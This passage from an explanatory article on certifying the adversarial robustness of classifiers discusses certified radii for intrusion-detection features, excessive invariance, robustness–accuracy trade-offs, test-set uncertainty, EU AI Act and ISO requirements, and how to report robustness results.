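The fourth column would be a misleading measure of protection against this attacker, because an l2 radius of 0.05 covers changes of only about 0.01 per feature when all the features the attacker can set change together. Counting only those features lowers the required radius. If the attacker could set all 82 features of HIKARI-2021, the required radius would be 0.453. With the study's noise level of 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 0.456, so nearly every input would need a unanimous vote to reach 0.453.

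Smoothing over the attacker's features doesn't by itself give higher certified accuracy than smoothing over an equally large random selection of features. In a comparison using models trained on noise in every feature, random selections averaged 72 percent certified accuracy and the attacker's features 70 percent. The reason to choose the attacker's features is that the defender wants a guarantee against changes to them, which a certificate for other features wouldn't provide.

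Even this certificate leaves out changes that an attacker can make. Li classes some features, such as average traffic rates, as indirectly controllable and holds them fixed, although an attacker may change them by sending different packets. The controllable features include on-off flags in the packet headers. Switching one flag is a change of size 1 on the scale used, more than twice the largest radius available at this noise level.

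Certified radii for images also often don't cover small movements or changes of lighting. Moving a white stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, one pixel to the right on a black background changes 40 pixels by the full brightness range. The size of this change is 1 in l-infinity and 6.3 in l2. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the range has an l2 size of 5.5. Both changes are far larger than the usual certified radii, though a person would still see the same object. Covering them requires a perturbation set defined by rotation angle, shift or brightness.

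A certificate for one input doesn't carry over to a new photograph of the same object. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images may lie far outside the certified regions around the old ones. The model may be just as robust on the new images, but the analyst has to measure again to find out.

### When a larger distance is worse

A large boundary distance is desirable only when the allowed changes don't alter the input's true category. If a loan applicant lost her whole income, the lender would want the model to reject her. A model that still approved her would have a large boundary distance because it ignored a change that should affect its decision. This is a serious fault, which researchers call excessive invariance.

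Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that a network's output can stay the same when the content of an image changes. They used a network that can also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the category scores of one image with the remaining internal values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A gradient-based search found similar failures in a standard 152-layer network. They set no limit on the size of the change, so the result doesn't show that the prediction fails to change when it should within any particular radius.

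*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist changes up to a fixed limit were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to edits within that limit that alter the input's true category.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used human judges to measure the problem on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image towards it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the judges chose the same new digit.

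| Allowed change | Made by | New digit according to people |
|---|---|---|
| few pixels (about 26 in successful cases) | program | 55% |
| every pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| every pixel by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| every pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| every pixel by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They then tested a published model that is proven to keep the correct label for 87 percent of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label for 96 percent but agreed with the human judges on only 63 percent. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12 percent. The proof is mathematically correct, but it defines the correct answer as the original label, even where people now see a different digit.

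These percentages mostly reflect how often the alterations succeeded. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on at most about 63 and 12 percent of the two sets. Because the alterations were deliberate, the percentages don't estimate how often a robust model misses a real change in ordinary use. They do show that a certificate can guarantee an error when its radius is larger than the distance to an input in a different true category.

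Ordinary training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On the images where the program had changed the digit with a limit of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, while five robust models agreed 8 to 27 percent of the time. Some of the five were designed for a different norm or a smaller limit. Training with small rotations and shifts helped, but networks trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

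A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical example shows how such a model can score well on test data. Suppose an input has two features. The first, x1, is always 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true category. The second, x2, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x1 in 99 percent of the collected data.

- A model that uses x1 is always right and has an l-infinity distance of 0.5.
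- A model that uses x2 is right 99 percent of the time and has an l-infinity distance of 1.

At a limit of 0.9, the second model has a measured robust accuracy of 99 percent and the first has zero. But a change of that size can alter the true category, and the second model's prediction stays the same even when it does. An analyst who compared the models at 0.9 would therefore choose the wrong one.

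A better norm can't solve the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same category closer together than inputs of different categories would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. This is because a nearest-neighbour classifier using such a measure would make no errors.

For natural photographs, analysts usually test radii smaller than those known to change the true category. The standard limits are 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. These results don't rule out small changes that matter, such as removing a tiny object from a photograph.

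Robustness at a small radius also doesn't show that a model divides images as people do. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), ImageNet models that are robust at 4/255 can have category boundaries that differ substantially from people's. The study examined four models closely and 17 others from RobustBench, but it used only one trained version of each, so the differences can't be attributed to particular designs. It concludes that researchers have to directly compare models with human judgements.

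### The cost of moving boundaries away

Even with the right perturbation set, moving the boundary away from inputs can reduce accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two effects. They define boundary susceptibility, B, as the share of the population that has a flip within a radius r. They also define two kinds of extra error, both relative to the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on unaltered inputs. E₀ is a model's extra error on unaltered inputs, and E_r is its extra error under the worst allowed changes. For every two-category classifier:

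½ × (E₀ + B) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B

A small E_r therefore requires both high accuracy on unperturbed inputs and few inputs near the boundary. These goals conflict when the correct category changes over a short distance.

For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At any value between 0.4 and 0.5, the correct category is B in 60 percent of cases and A in the rest. At all other values, it is A in 60 percent of cases and B in the rest. A classifier that answers B only between 0.4 and 0.5 makes as few errors as possible on unaltered inputs. With r = 0.01, however, an attacker can flip its answer for the 4 percent of inputs within 0.01 of either end of that range. The attacker can therefore always cause an error on those inputs, which raises their error rate from 40 to 100 percent and the overall rate by 2.4 percentage points.

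A classifier that always answers A has no boundary, so its susceptibility is zero. In the strip it is wrong 60 percent of the time instead of 40, which raises its overall error by 2 percentage points with or without an attacker. It is still the better choice under attack when r is 0.01. At r = 0.005, having the boundary adds only 1.2 points of error under attack, so the classifier with the boundary is better.

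Zhang and colleagues calculate how strong this conflict can be when a method learns the boundary from n examples. In one case with a single feature and r = 1/√n, requiring the best possible rate of ordinary accuracy multiplies the extra error under attack by a factor that grows as n^(1/24). For a million examples, that factor is about 1.8, ignoring constants. Both kinds of error still shrink towards zero as n grows. The result concerns the worst case over a broad class of possible data, so it proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable but doesn't measure it for any trained network.

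### From test inputs to inputs in use

A mean distance can hide the inputs that matter most, which are those closest to the boundary. Suppose two models both have a mean distance of 0.5. Model 1's distances are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Model 2 has a distance of 0.55 for 90% of inputs and 0.05 for the rest.

| Allowed change | Inputs with a flip, model 1 | Inputs with a flip, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
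| 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

Model 1 is clearly better for an expected input error of 0.1, and model 2 for an error of 0.5. Model 2 would rank higher by the median in both cases. The full robustness curves show the difference, including where they cross.

The limited size of a test set also makes its results uncertain. Li tested 160 traffic records from CIC-IDS-2018, so the certified accuracy of 76 percent at a radius of 0.05 has a 95 percent interval of 69 to 82 percent. Even if none of 1,000 test inputs can be made to change class within some radius, the share in the population that can could still be about 0.3 percent, or 30,000 of the ten million decisions a service might make in a year.

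These intervals apply only if the test inputs come from the same population as the inputs the model receives in use. Li chose 40 records from each category wherever the data set had enough, but most traffic in real networks is usually normal. Suppose a model has certified accuracy of 90 percent on normal traffic and 60 percent on each of three types of attack. With equal numbers from all four categories, the average is 67.5 percent. In traffic that is 99 percent normal, it is 89.7 percent. A defender who wants to know how well the model detects altered attacks needs the 60 percent figure, which neither average shows.

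When an attacker can choose which input to alter, the smallest boundary distances matter more than the average. If one malicious file in ten can be altered within the attacker's limit to flip the model's decision, a single random file has a 10 percent chance of getting past the model. An attacker with 20 unrelated files has an 88 percent chance that at least one will.

### What the law and technical standards require

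Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model err and other attacks, such as manipulation of training data.

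The article doesn't specify a norm, a radius or a minimum robust accuracy. A certificate can be part of a provider's evidence, but it covers only one of the risks the article lists. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

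The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to prove properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays the same over a stated set of inputs. Neither part sets a minimum radius for all models, since a suitable radius depends on the application.

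Cullen and colleagues also cite the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They read both as requiring continuous monitoring, which a single measurement before release can't replace.

### How to state a result completely

To judge a robustness result, a reader needs to know which model, changes and inputs it covers and what kind of evidence supports it. The last column of the table gives these details for Murray's result on handwritten digits.

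| Element | What to name | Murray's digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the exact version, and for smoothing the averaged classifier with its noise level | a small, fully connected network |
| Arithmetic | the number format, and whether the bound includes rounding errors | 32-bit, rounding included |
| Perturbation set | norm, size, units, valid range and any fixed features | l2 changes of up to 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 |
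| Input population | source, number and method of selection | the 10,000 standard MNIST test images |
| Kind of bound | exact distance, flip found by search, proof or statistical certificate | proof |
| Confidence | for each input, and for the population | no sampling error for each image, about ±0.4 points for similar images |
| Result | the share, and whether it includes misclassified inputs | 95.5% certified, whether or not correctly classified |

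Describing the network as "95.5 percent robust" would leave out most of this, including that some of the certified images have the wrong label.

If the result comes from a search, the report should also name the software, settings and number of evaluations. Combining a search with a proof gives a range. Suppose a search finds flips within the radius for 80 of 1,000 test inputs, and a verifier proves that 850 others have none. The remaining 70 are unresolved, so between 8 and 15 percent of the test inputs have a flip within the radius. Allowing for sampling error at 95 percent confidence widens the range for the population to between about 6 and 17 percent.
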